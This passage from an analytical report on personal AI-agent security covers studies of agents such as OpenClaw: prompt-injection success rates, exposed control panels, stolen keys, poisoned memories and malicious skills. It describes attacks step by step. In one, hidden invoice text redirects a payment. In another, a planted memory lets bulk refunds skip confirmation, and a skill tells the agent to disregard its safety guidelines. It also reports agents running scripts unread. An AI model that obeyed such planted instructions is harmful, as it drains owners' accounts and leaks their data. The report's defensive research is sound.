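Treating attempts as independent overestimates how many scenarios attackers will break, because some scenarios are far weaker than others. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 with a computer screen and no safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The other 13 withstood every attempt, but an attacker who found the weak one could exploit it repeatedly.

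Attackers can also learn from failure and become more likely to succeed on later attempts. In Gray Swan's competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Against some models, the success rate rose after someone found a trick that worked in many scenarios. A vendor can lower the rate again if it notices the attempts and blocks the attacker or updates the model.

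Owners' risks are also linked, because so many owners use the same model. A trick might fail on nearly all of their agents for months and then work on a large share of them after a model update.

Suppose 100 competent attacks reach an owner's agent in a year. For the chance of any success to stay below 1%, each attack could work no more than about 0.01% of the time. A single Gray Swan attack works against Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time, which would give a yearly risk of about 18% if the attempts were independent. That probably overstates the risk for most people, because Gray Swan's attacks had already beaten other models and ordinary spammers wouldn't have such good ones. But it suggests that even the best models need to improve roughly twentyfold before an owner could rely on training alone against capable attackers.

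### Hosted models and home models

An owner who switches from a good hosted model to an open-weight one for handling the plumber's invoice probably makes the agent easier to manipulate. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against all the models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. That Qwen model has almost seven times as many parameters as the model on Buterin's laptop, so a large open model isn't necessarily safe.

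The evidence is thinner for models that fit on a home computer. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly on Gray Swan's tracker, but home users tend to choose small Qwen models instead. Qwen3-4B is small enough, and before its extra training, one automated attack tool succeeded against it in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks. But it has about a seventh as many parameters as Qwen 3.8 27B, which might resist much better.

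Training can make small models much more resistant to injection. After the training that rewarded varied attacks, ready-made injections on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, even against models as small as Qwen3-4B. The weakness of small models may therefore have more to do with training than with size, and a community project could publish a hardened model for everyone to download. Users would still need good evidence that the hardening worked. SecAlign was also an open-weight model trained to resist injection, and attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time.

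Home users can't count on attackers ignoring them either. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A criminal who develops an attack for a popular hosted agent may therefore be able to use it on many home agents without extra work. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model in private, while a vendor has some chance of noticing repeated attacks on its service.

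A home agent can compensate with strict limits in its harness, as Buterin's messaging daemon does. Without them, the agent keeps the owner's mail away from a vendor but gives a dishonest plumber a better chance of getting into the joint account.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public evidence of serious harm is still scarce. In an April 2026 study, Google searched for familiar injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google used Gemini to assess whether each phrase seemed out of place, and people checked the results.

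Most of the injections Google found were mild. Some website owners had planted jokes, and others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or leave the site alone. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these looked like pranks or experiments, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying count, so the rise could be from a very small number.

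Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this with findings from the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

These findings suggest that an agent reading ordinary web pages in early 2026 would seldom have encountered a dangerous injection, but they don't show that it would have resisted one. The search left out email and most social media, and it could easily miss a plausible message without the familiar phrases, like the restructuring email in OpenAI's test. The search ended months before Muse and dots gave millions of people's agents access to email and money. Google expects attacks to become more common as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

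Some successful attacks may also go unreported. If an agent pays the wrong account and then tells the owner that the plumber has been paid, the owner may not find out until the plumber complains. Even then, the loss would look like ordinary invoice fraud.

One test closely resembles the plumber's bill. In CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong of the security company Cloudsine describes giving an agent invoices in a simulated banking environment. White text that a person couldn't see contained instructions to send the money elsewhere. The agent followed them, though his team hadn't considered the system especially vulnerable. CNA doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how often or whether it would work on Muse or a dot.

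### A test that could settle the question

In a convincing test, skilled attackers would target a complete product, such as a dot with all its safeguards on, while it did ordinary jobs for simulated owners. They would know how the defences worked, have months to adapt and be offered large prizes for success. Gray Swan's relaunched contest for attacks on AI agents could attract suitable people, since it offers $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The organisers would count every harmful action, including those the agent admitted to, and report how many legitimate bills it paid. They would also run the same attacks on a home agent.

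Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success, spread over many kinds of task. If a hosted agent achieved that while still paying the bills, vendors could reasonably claim that training and classifiers had made injection rare enough for everyday use. If a few skilled attackers kept getting through, as they did with the twelve defences, the joint account would need protection that still works after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

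## Are keys and data safer on the owner's machine?

An attacker who steals the token for the joint account doesn't need to manipulate the agent. Keeping the token on the owner's machine protects it from a break-in at a vendor, but its safety then depends on how well the owner secures that machine. The token may still leave the machine, because the agent has to use it.

### From the settings file to the bank

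If the owner connects the joint account by pasting an access token into a home agent's settings, the harness may save the token in a file. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) quote a Reddit user who complains that OpenClaw "keeps your logins, bank tokens, and keys in basic text files". Any program running under the owner's user account can usually open such a file.

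When the plumber's bill arrives, the model outputs a payment request. The harness runs the payment tool, which attaches the token to a message and sends it to the bank, so the model never needs the token.

The token can still end up in the model's context. Akhond and colleagues use dummy secrets and a Reddit report to reconstruct one way this could happen. The owner asks the agent to find out why a program isn't working. The agent opens a settings file that contains keys, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt. The keys might then appear in the agent's answer or in a note it saves to memory. A tool can also print a key, for example in an error message, and the harness may copy that output into a log that stays on the disk for months.

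If the model is hosted, the harness sends the whole prompt to the vendor, including any key in it. The vendor gets the key even if nobody attacks the system or decides to share the key. Running the harness on the owner's machine doesn't prevent this unless the model is local too.

An agent that can read a key can also be tricked into sending it to someone. Varonis, a security company, sent an OpenClaw agent phishing emails like those criminals send to office workers. Bansal reports in *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics* that the agent gave away cloud credentials, database secrets and customer records. Varonis tested two hosted models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that settings designed to make the agent cautious about phishing didn't fully prevent the leaks.

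### OpenClaw's exposed control panels

Most of the evidence about self-run agents comes from OpenClaw, because so many people installed it so quickly. Owners control it through a gateway, the part of the harness that receives commands and passes them to the agent and any connected devices. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. But some owners open the gateway to the internet so they can reach their agent from elsewhere.

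Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, saw the number of visible OpenClaw control panels grow from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, by 31 January 2026. Most of them still required a token for access, so an exposed panel didn't necessarily give outsiders access to the owner's data. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported over 40,000 exposed instances and flagged 35.4% of those it observed as vulnerable to attackers running their own programs on the machine.

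These counts depend heavily on the method. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances when it searched by page title and 40,214 when it searched by the site's icon. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) cites more than 500,000 instances, while CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, gives a Censys count of 63,070 live ones. None of these figures shows the risk to a typical owner, because the number of people who kept their gateways closed is unknown.

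*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that hundreds of exposed panels were leaking complete settings files, including keys.

Many of these agents ran on rented servers rather than home computers. Censys found at least 30% of the exposed instances on Alibaba's cloud, though it warns that its scans may cover some networks better than others. Someone who rents a server has to secure it like a home computer and also trust the company that runs it.

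### When the gateway was closed

Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't fully protect owners either. On 1 February 2026, depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* described how one visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the agent and the computer.

The attack exploited two mistakes in OpenClaw. First, its control page accepted a new gateway address from a link and immediately sent the owner's access token there. If the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, an attacker couldn't use the token to connect directly. But OpenClaw also didn't check which website a connection came from, so the malicious page could send commands through the owner's browser, which was running on that computer.

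The token also let its holder change OpenClaw's safety settings. An attacker who had it could turn off approval requests and make commands run outside the sandbox, even though both protections were working as designed.

OpenClaw's developers fixed this, and a few weeks later Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reported a separate attack. The owner only had to visit a malicious site while the gateway was running with a password. A script on the site could guess hundreds of passwords a second, because OpenClaw did not apply its limit on failed attempts to connections from the same computer. Once the script found the password, OpenClaw approved the attacker as a new device without asking the owner. A long random token would have resisted the guessing, but many people choose passwords they can remember.

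In both cases, the developers assumed that a connection from the owner's computer came from the owner. But browsers routinely run code written by strangers, so the assumption was wrong even for owners who had never exposed anything to the internet.

The developers fixed the second flaw within 24 hours, which Oasis Security rightly calls impressive for a volunteer project, but each owner then had to install the fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that 470 security advisories were filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. The number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, since one coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories, but few owners could keep track of so many.

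These are mostly familiar kinds of mistake. One researcher who found early flaws told 404 Media that all of them had been problems in ordinary software for decades. This favours home agents in the long run, because developers know how to fix such flaws, whereas nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely. OpenClaw's record reflects a young program that spread too fast, and a more mature one could do much better.

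### Ordinary malware

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, reported that malware on an owner's computer had copied the agent's files, including the gateway token, the agent's identity file and memories, and a private key that identified the device. A better gateway wouldn't have protected this owner.

The thief probably wasn't looking for an agent. The malware searched for file types and folder names associated with secrets, and Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that it was likely a variant of Vidar, a ready-made program in use since 2018. Hudson Rock expects criminals to build tools specifically for agents' files. The company sells protection against such theft and described only one infection, but its prediction is plausible because criminals already build tools to steal browsers' files.

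The memories may be the worst loss, because the owner can cancel a token but can't take back months of notes about private messages and appointments. Without the agent, much of that information might never have been written down in one folder.

### What owners and developers report

Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out likely security reports, then checked these by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page.

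They matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Problems with access, such as open gateways and agents with overly broad permissions, accounted for 184 of them. Another 96 involved exposed data, 87 involved untrusted input (including prompt injection), and 61 involved unsafe execution, often through skills. Only 35 were classified as badly protected credentials, although a leaked key could also count as exposed data.

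The study shows which problems people notice, and access problems come up far more often than any other kind. It doesn't show how often owners come to harm. Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses, and they say that their counts are not estimates of how common the problems are. The 162 posts produced 329 instances, so a single post could count several times. Some posts were not first-hand. One reads like a summary of a scan, warning of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways" (Clawdbot was OpenClaw's first name). Several posts about the same news story could also each add to the counts.

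The models may also have missed posts. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 rejected posts and found no mistakes, but a 1% error rate would still produce that result about 13% of the time. In a collection this large, a 1% error rate would mean more missed posts than the 162 they kept.

The most serious gap is that people can report only what they notice. An owner may discover that an agent sent unwanted Discord messages, as one Reddit user did, but someone whose token was copied without their knowledge cannot report it. The study also does not include hosted agents. OpenClaw's faults are listed on a public page, while a vendor can keep many of its own private, so OpenClaw would look worse even if the two were equally secure.

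### Hosted agents have had similar flaws

Manus is a hosted agent that Meta acquired, according to Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*. It gives each task a separate cloud machine and can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and the payment company Stripe. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed a hidden instruction to a mailbox that Manus could read. Manus recognised the instruction and warned the user. When the researchers then disguised code in an unusual format, Manus decoded it and ran it on the server before warning the user.

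The code was a harmless test, so the researchers showed that an email could run a program on the agent's machine, but not that it could empty the mailbox. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program. The attack no longer works, and owners did not have to install a fix.

Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an older flaw that let injected text make Manus open part of its cloud machine to the public without asking. That machine included a code editor, and the editor's password was in a settings file on the same machine. The vendor had made possible the same combination of public access and a readable password that careless OpenClaw owners created. But a machine created for one task should contain much less than a family laptop.

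Vendors aren't always quicker to fix security flaws. Claude for Chrome works inside the owner's browser but uses Anthropic's hosted model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that another browser extension could fake a click and start one of nine preset tasks, including one that reads the owner's Gmail. The rogue extension didn't need a Gmail password, because Claude already had access. By default, the owner still had to approve the task, unless they had chosen "Act without asking". Anthropic had narrowed an earlier version of the problem in May 2026, but the rest was still unfixed on 14 July, eight releases later.

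### Many owners' keys in one place

A thief who breaks into a vendor may get millions of keys, far more than the one household's keys on an infected home computer. For example, a badly configured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had exposed 1.5 million agent API keys and more than 35,000 email addresses four days after the site's launch, according to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*. Some of those agents may well have run on home computers, but the keys they used for Moltbook were still in its database.

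Moltbook was a hurried experiment, and large vendors have far better security teams, but they are also far more attractive targets. Still, storing many people's keys with one vendor isn't necessarily worse for an individual owner. If, each year, a home computer has a 1% chance of infection and a vendor has a 1% chance of losing everyone's keys, the owner's chance of losing a key is the same, but the vendor's failure affects everyone on the same day. The vendor might then cancel all the keys at once, whereas someone who keeps keys on a home computer may not find out about the theft.

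The vendor's staff are a separate concern. A hosted agent has to read mail while its owner is asleep, so the vendor's systems normally must be able to unlock the mail token without the owner. Encrypting the stored token protects it if someone steals a disk, but not from an employee with enough access or a court that orders the vendor to hand over data. Internal rules can make staff access rare, but the owner can't check them. Meta's promised owner-held key and attested cloud computers, which can prove what software they have loaded, are both meant to remove the vendor's access.

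If the agent and its model both run at home, investigators would have to get the data from the owner or from another company that has a copy. The mail provider usually has a copy of the owner's mail, such as the plumber's invoice, and a court can order the provider to hand it over wherever the agent runs. A home agent therefore offers more legal protection for data that is stored nowhere else, such as its own memories and the owner's local files.

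### Hiding keys and limiting what they can do

The most common way to keep a key from the model is a credential broker, a separate program that stores the key and uses it for the agent. For example, the model sends a request to pay a plumber, without the bank token. The broker checks the destination, adds the token, forwards the request, and removes any trace of the token from the reply. Claude Duet and Muse already hide credentials from the model in broadly this way.

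A home agent can use a broker too, but the broker has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw typically has the same privileges as its owner, and that an injection could in theory lead it to change its own code or settings. An agent with those privileges could also open the broker's files. The broker also has to attach the bank token only to messages sent to the bank's address. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could leak the token by asking the broker to send a payment request to the attacker's server.

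Owners can also make each key less powerful. One Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues advises giving the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes to code, not make them. Oasis Security recommends access that lasts for one session and covers one task. If the tokens in the stolen OpenClaw files had expired after an hour, they would have been nearly useless to the thief. But obtaining each new token requires a longer-lasting credential, which also needs protection. Owners can also limit access only as far as each service allows. A mail provider may let an agent read either all messages or none, even when the job requires only the plumber's.

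Spending limits reduce the loss when the other measures fail. TechRadar advises setting them with the company that provides the model as well as in OpenClaw. A limit inside the agent's own settings might fail along with the agent. One Reddit user's agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The flaw depthfirst found is another reason to set limits outside OpenClaw, since an attacker with the gateway token could change OpenClaw's settings but not a limit at the bank. Buterin's suggested daily cap for wallets works on the same principle.

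None of this stops a manipulated agent from paying the wrong person. Suppose hidden text in the plumber's email leads the model to replace the plumber's account number with a criminal's and request a payment of $240. The broker confirms that the request is going to the real bank and adds the token. The bank receives a valid request from an authorised agent and pays it. The payment goes through even though the key has stayed secret. A one-hour token wouldn't prevent it, because the agent uses the token within the hour, and a $300 limit wouldn't either.

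A capability of the kind Hardy proposed, limited to the plumber's known account, would have stopped it.

The attack also works when the model runs on the user's own device. Mint Security built two simple agents on the local language model in Google's Chrome browser. A single comment on a blog could make an agent transfer money through a bank page open in another tab, or send the contents of every other tab to an attacker. No key was stolen, and no prompt had to go to a vendor. Because the company built the agents itself and kept them minimal, this is weak evidence of how often a well-defended agent would fail.

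### The trade between home and vendor

A home agent with a local model gives the owner more privacy. No model vendor receives the prompts, a vendor's staff can't read the agent's memories, and a breach at a vendor doesn't expose the owner's tokens. But the owner has to deal with malware, open gateways and frequent security fixes. The vendor of a hosted agent takes over most of that work and is better at it. Hosting also keeps credentials away from malware that copies files from a home computer, though malware on that computer might still hijack a logged-in session with the agent. In using a hosted agent, the owner has to trust the vendor's staff, accept the vendor's legal obligations and risk a breach that affects all its customers.

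Running OpenClaw at home with a hosted model is the hardest choice to defend on security grounds, because the owner has to protect the keys and the vendor still receives the owner's mail. This setup does make it easy to change vendors, which may be worth something to people who worry more about whether the agent acts in their interest than about theft of their keys or data.

For someone who rarely installs updates, keys are probably safer with a competent vendor that uses a broker. Someone who maintains a separate machine, keeps its gateway closed and runs a local model can reasonably expect better privacy at home. Either could still lose $240 through a payment to a false account number.

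## Can an agent that remembers and installs add-ons stay trustworthy?

A false account number that reaches the agent's memory can redirect payments long after the owner has deleted the plumber's email.

An injection into a plain chatbot normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, but a personal agent begins each session by loading files it kept from earlier ones. OpenClaw copies several of these files into the system prompt, the opening text that models learn to treat as instructions from whoever runs the agent. If the agent saves a sentence from a stranger's email in one of them, that sentence can become one of the agent's own rules in later sessions. A filter on incoming mail won't catch it then, because the agent loads it from its own files.

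McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for the security company HiddenLayer in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and ran a program that added text to its list of recurring tasks. OpenClaw loads that list in every session and by default works through it every 30 minutes, so the agent kept checking the researchers' server for new instructions and carrying them out. Another injection led the agent to edit its memories so that it wrote only in capital letters in every later chat.

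McCauley and colleagues give no success rate, and they tested OpenClaw's default settings, which had no sandbox and no approval requests. Stricter settings could have blocked the program. But an agent that takes notes can save a false note without running any program.

### Poisoned memories, identities and skills

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how far planted state changes an agent's behaviour. They divide persistent state into three parts:

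- Knowledge is what the agent has learned, such as the plumber's account number or the owner's habits.
- Identity covers the agent's character and rules, and its profile of the owner. A planted entry could name a stranger as the owner's bookkeeper.
- Capability is the agent's collection of skills, including any scripts in them.

Researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to a live Gmail account, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. In six of their twelve scenarios, the agent leaked private data, such as a passport scan or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it did damage that is hard to undo, such as refunding every recent customer or deleting its own files.

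In most attacks, the researchers planted a false memory, identity entry or skill in one session, then sent a request to trigger it in a second. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. They ran each model through 88 cases five times.

| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
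| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

One scenario shows why a false memory works so well. Normally, OpenClaw asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds. The researchers had it record that its owner issued such refunds regularly. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", it sent the refunds without asking for confirmation. The model could still recognise a risky action, but the false memory made this one look routine.

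Three of the four models saved the false long-term memory at least 98% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 75% of the time. Once saved, the memory led to the harmful action in 80% to 100% of cases.

The results were most lopsided for skills, where Opus 4.6 carried out malicious instructions in a skill's text 3.3% of the time but those in a script every time, because it ran the script without reading it. Training a model to resist manipulation can't help much if the model never reads the code it runs.

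The researchers sent their messages through Telegram, an app that owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so they measured how readily an agent changes its memory when someone on the owner's channel tells it to. The figures don't show how often a dishonest plumber would succeed by email, because an email would have to get past whatever resistance the model has to outside text. The capability figures also apply only if the owner has already installed the bad skill.

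An earlier study with a similar gap, *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), introduced the Personalized Agent Security Bench, which tests OpenClaw with simulated web pages, fake secrets used to detect leaks, and 131 risky skills from its public registry. In the main test, hidden text in the result of the agent's first step tried to make it use a particular skill in the second, for example to move money. This worked between 34.2% and 66.8% of the time, depending on the model and the wording. Placing protective text around the input reduced the range to 10.5% to 22.0%, but the study used standard attacks that nobody had adapted to that defence.

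The benchmark also has 160 memory cases. Attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory 54.0% to 62.5% of the time, and changed one 60.4% to 71.5% of the time. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate of changes to between 17.3% and 20.4%. But Wang, Xu and colleagues directly gave the models the instructions to change memory, as a user would, and the models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) were already old. HiddenLayer's web page shows that outside text can reach an agent's memory, but how often this would happen with a current model is unknown.

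### Advice to the agent as a defence

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst after poisoning. Each defence was written advice placed in a different part of the agent's state.

Adding facts to memory, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, reduced the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Adding rules to an identity file, such as confirming before acting on outside services, reduced it only to 55.0%. The best defence was a security skill that had the agent work through a checklist before any consequential action. One check was whether the owner had clearly requested the action or the agent had inferred it from stored notes. With this skill, knowledge attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time and identity attacks 9.2%.

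The checklist did much less against malicious skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because it isn't applied when a script runs. It also had to be loaded at the start of every session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, and knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time. An owner who only installed the security skill would therefore have gained very little.

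### Why skills are hard to check

A skill can do harm through its text alone. 1Password, the password-manager company, points out that the common specification for skills puts no limits on what the text may contain, so it can include commands for the agent to run or for the owner to paste into the computer's command line. A scanner for malicious code may therefore find nothing in a skill whose instructions have the agent download that code from elsewhere.

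An installed skill has the same authority as the agent, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, so a malicious one can act through accounts where the owner is already signed in. The owner usually approves this access once. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill advertised as an animated-image maker could download ransomware without asking for approval again.

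Criminals soon used ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, to distribute malware. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) counts more than 230 malicious skills that appeared there and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their convincing instructions led people to install the malware themselves. Unit 42 found two supposed trading assistants that required a malicious set-up step before they would work, and ClawHub had labelled one of them "Pass".

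A popular skill isn't necessarily safe either. Chang, Narajala and Habler, at Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to the top of the rankings. It silently sent data to its author's server and instructed the agent to disregard its safety guidelines. Skills can also have lasting effects. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub, identifies likely malicious skills, including one that fills the agent's memory with text chosen by an attacker.

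### How many skills are malicious?

Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* quotes a warning that roughly 15% of skills contained malicious instructions. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 26% of 31,000 skills, but the two figures measure different things.

The 15% figure is hard to assess because the sentence Buterin quotes refers only to "the skills we've seen", with no sample size, marketplace or method.

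Cisco's figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They collected these in December 2025 from two marketplaces, neither of which was ClawHub. They counted carelessness as well as malice, including skills that ask for more permissions than they need. They also counted many legitimate security tools, which have to do suspicious-looking things. Only 5.2% of the skills had features that strongly suggested malicious intent, and this is the figure to compare with Buterin's 15%. It may be too low, because 17.3% of the skills first collected had already disappeared, and marketplaces probably delete malicious skills more often than others.

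Other counts vary even more. Snyk, a security company, found a critical problem in 13.4% of skills, but this category includes exposed passwords as well as malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) reports the marketplace's own automated verdicts on 67,453 public skills at the end of May 2026. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) describes an early audit by Koi Security.

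| Count | Skills checked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two other marketplaces | Any vulnerability; strong signs of malice | 26.1%; 5.2% |
| Koi Security, in Koc and colleagues | 2,857 from ClawHub | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | Not given | Malicious payload | About 17% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Critical problem; any flaw | 13.4%; 36.8% |
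| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub | Malicious; suspicious | 0.3%; 37.8% |

Audits may disagree about the share of malicious skills largely because they were done at different times. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what looked like a single campaign. Without that campaign, its rate would have been 0.2%, close to the marketplace's figure in May. An audit done during a wave of malicious uploads will therefore find a much higher rate than one done after moderators have removed them.

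The May figure also has weaknesses. The OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the marketplace, helped write the study, and the verdicts came from a language model. Koc and colleagues warn that their data isn't an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

Someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's rate, and about a 3% chance at the marketplace's rate in May. Nobody chooses skills at random, but even a 3% chance is uncomfortable when the agent has access to a joint account.

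Flawed skills are much more common than malicious ones in every count that covers both. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found that many of the OpenClaw skills it flagged as dangerous were just badly made. A flawed skill can still expose a bank token, but its author might fix it if someone reports the flaw.

### Signatures and reviews

In February 2026, according to McCauley and colleagues, anyone with a GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, and users could not tell an official Slack skill from an imitation. Digital signatures would help by showing who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it since. By the end of May, ClawHub was scanning skills before publication, but signing was still a proposal.

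A signature doesn't guarantee that a skill's publisher is honest or careful. One skill for controlling Roku televisions would have passed a check of its author's identity because it came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but Koc and colleagues report that it also accepted commands by routes its description didn't properly disclose.

Someone therefore has to review the contents too, and automated reviewers rarely agree. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one, which they attributed to the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for, flagged 6.8%. The second figure is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14 of the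 others.

The founder of ClawSecure, a company that audits skills, says in eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* that scanning a skill at installation isn't enough, because its code can change later. Each update would need a new review and signature, and the harness would have to refuse any script that fetched unreviewed code. *ClawdPwned* also proposes that every skill declare the permissions it needs. If the harness enforced those permissions, a calendar skill couldn't use the bank token, even if its script tried to.

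Most owners would lose little from this. Someone who wants help with bills and appointments could manage with a dozen reviewed skills and rarely miss the other 67,000. People who enjoy trying new skills every week would lose more.

### Protecting the files an agent obeys

Operating systems often prevent a program from changing its own instructions while it runs. McCauley and colleagues want a similar restriction for agents. Ordinary software would let the agent read its rules and skills but not edit them, and would require the owner's approval for any change.

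Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which the agent had a written instruction to show its owner any lasting change to its identity and memory files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates that got through, such as noting a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. They conclude that an agent must give up much of its learning to be safe.

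That probably overstates the downside. The instruction told the agent to wait for the owner, so many of the "blocked" updates may have been requests for approval that a real owner would have granted. The test does show that the models couldn't tell which changes were safe to make without asking.

Approving changes then takes the owner's attention, and how much depends on the file. An agent's rules might change a few times a year, so approving each change is easy. Its memory may change many times a day, and an owner who has to approve every note will soon approve them all without checking, much as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Locking the identity files and the skills makes sense, but memory needs a less demanding safeguard.

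### Knowing where a memory came from

The harness could extend information-flow control labels to memory by attaching a source to each note, for example "from an email by the plumber, 14 October" or "from the owner". This would help most with planted claims about whom the owner trusts. Wang, Tu and colleagues observe that someone can check a false fact against outside records, but there is no such record of the owner's trust. The label would at least show that the claim did not come from the owner.

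The harness has to write this label itself, because a manipulated model could record the plumber's claim as the owner's. A summary that mixes sources has to carry the label of the least trusted one, so after a year of condensing mail and conversations, most of the agent's memory might have the lowest level of trust. Neither of the two studies of poisoned memory tested such labels, so the case for them rests on reasoning so far.

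Labels would also make it easier to undo damage. When an agent's files are plain text, restoring an older copy is simple, and Wang, Tu and colleagues backed up and restored theirs during the test, but it is hard to know how far back to go. A false account number saved in October might cause no harm until the next boiler repair in April, and returning to the October copy would erase six months of legitimate learning. With labels, the owner could delete only what came from that email.

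Uninstalling a bad skill may not be enough, either. Oathe, which audits skills, says VirusTotal found that some malicious ones add instructions to the agent's identity file, which remain after the skill is removed. Restoring the file doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. Owners of dots have even fewer options, since in December the only way to clear what a dot had retained was to delete the dot.

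An agent can learn a lot without being able to give itself new authority. If it wrongly remembers that the owner likes morning appointments, the owner gets an inconvenient appointment. A wrong account number is more dangerous, so account numbers could go on a separate list of payees that the agent can read but only the owner can change. Some memories are harder to classify. A note that the owner's sister is allowed to know when the house is empty looks like an ordinary family detail, but it is also a permission, which software would have trouble recognising.

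## Can an agent be restricted and still be useful?

A payee list that only the owner can edit is a minor inconvenience, but many other restrictions make an agent much less useful. An agent that can't read email is safe from anything in the plumber's message, but it also can't find the invoice. The most promising designs let the agent read the email while preventing the email's contents from determining what the agent does next.

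### One model plans and another reads

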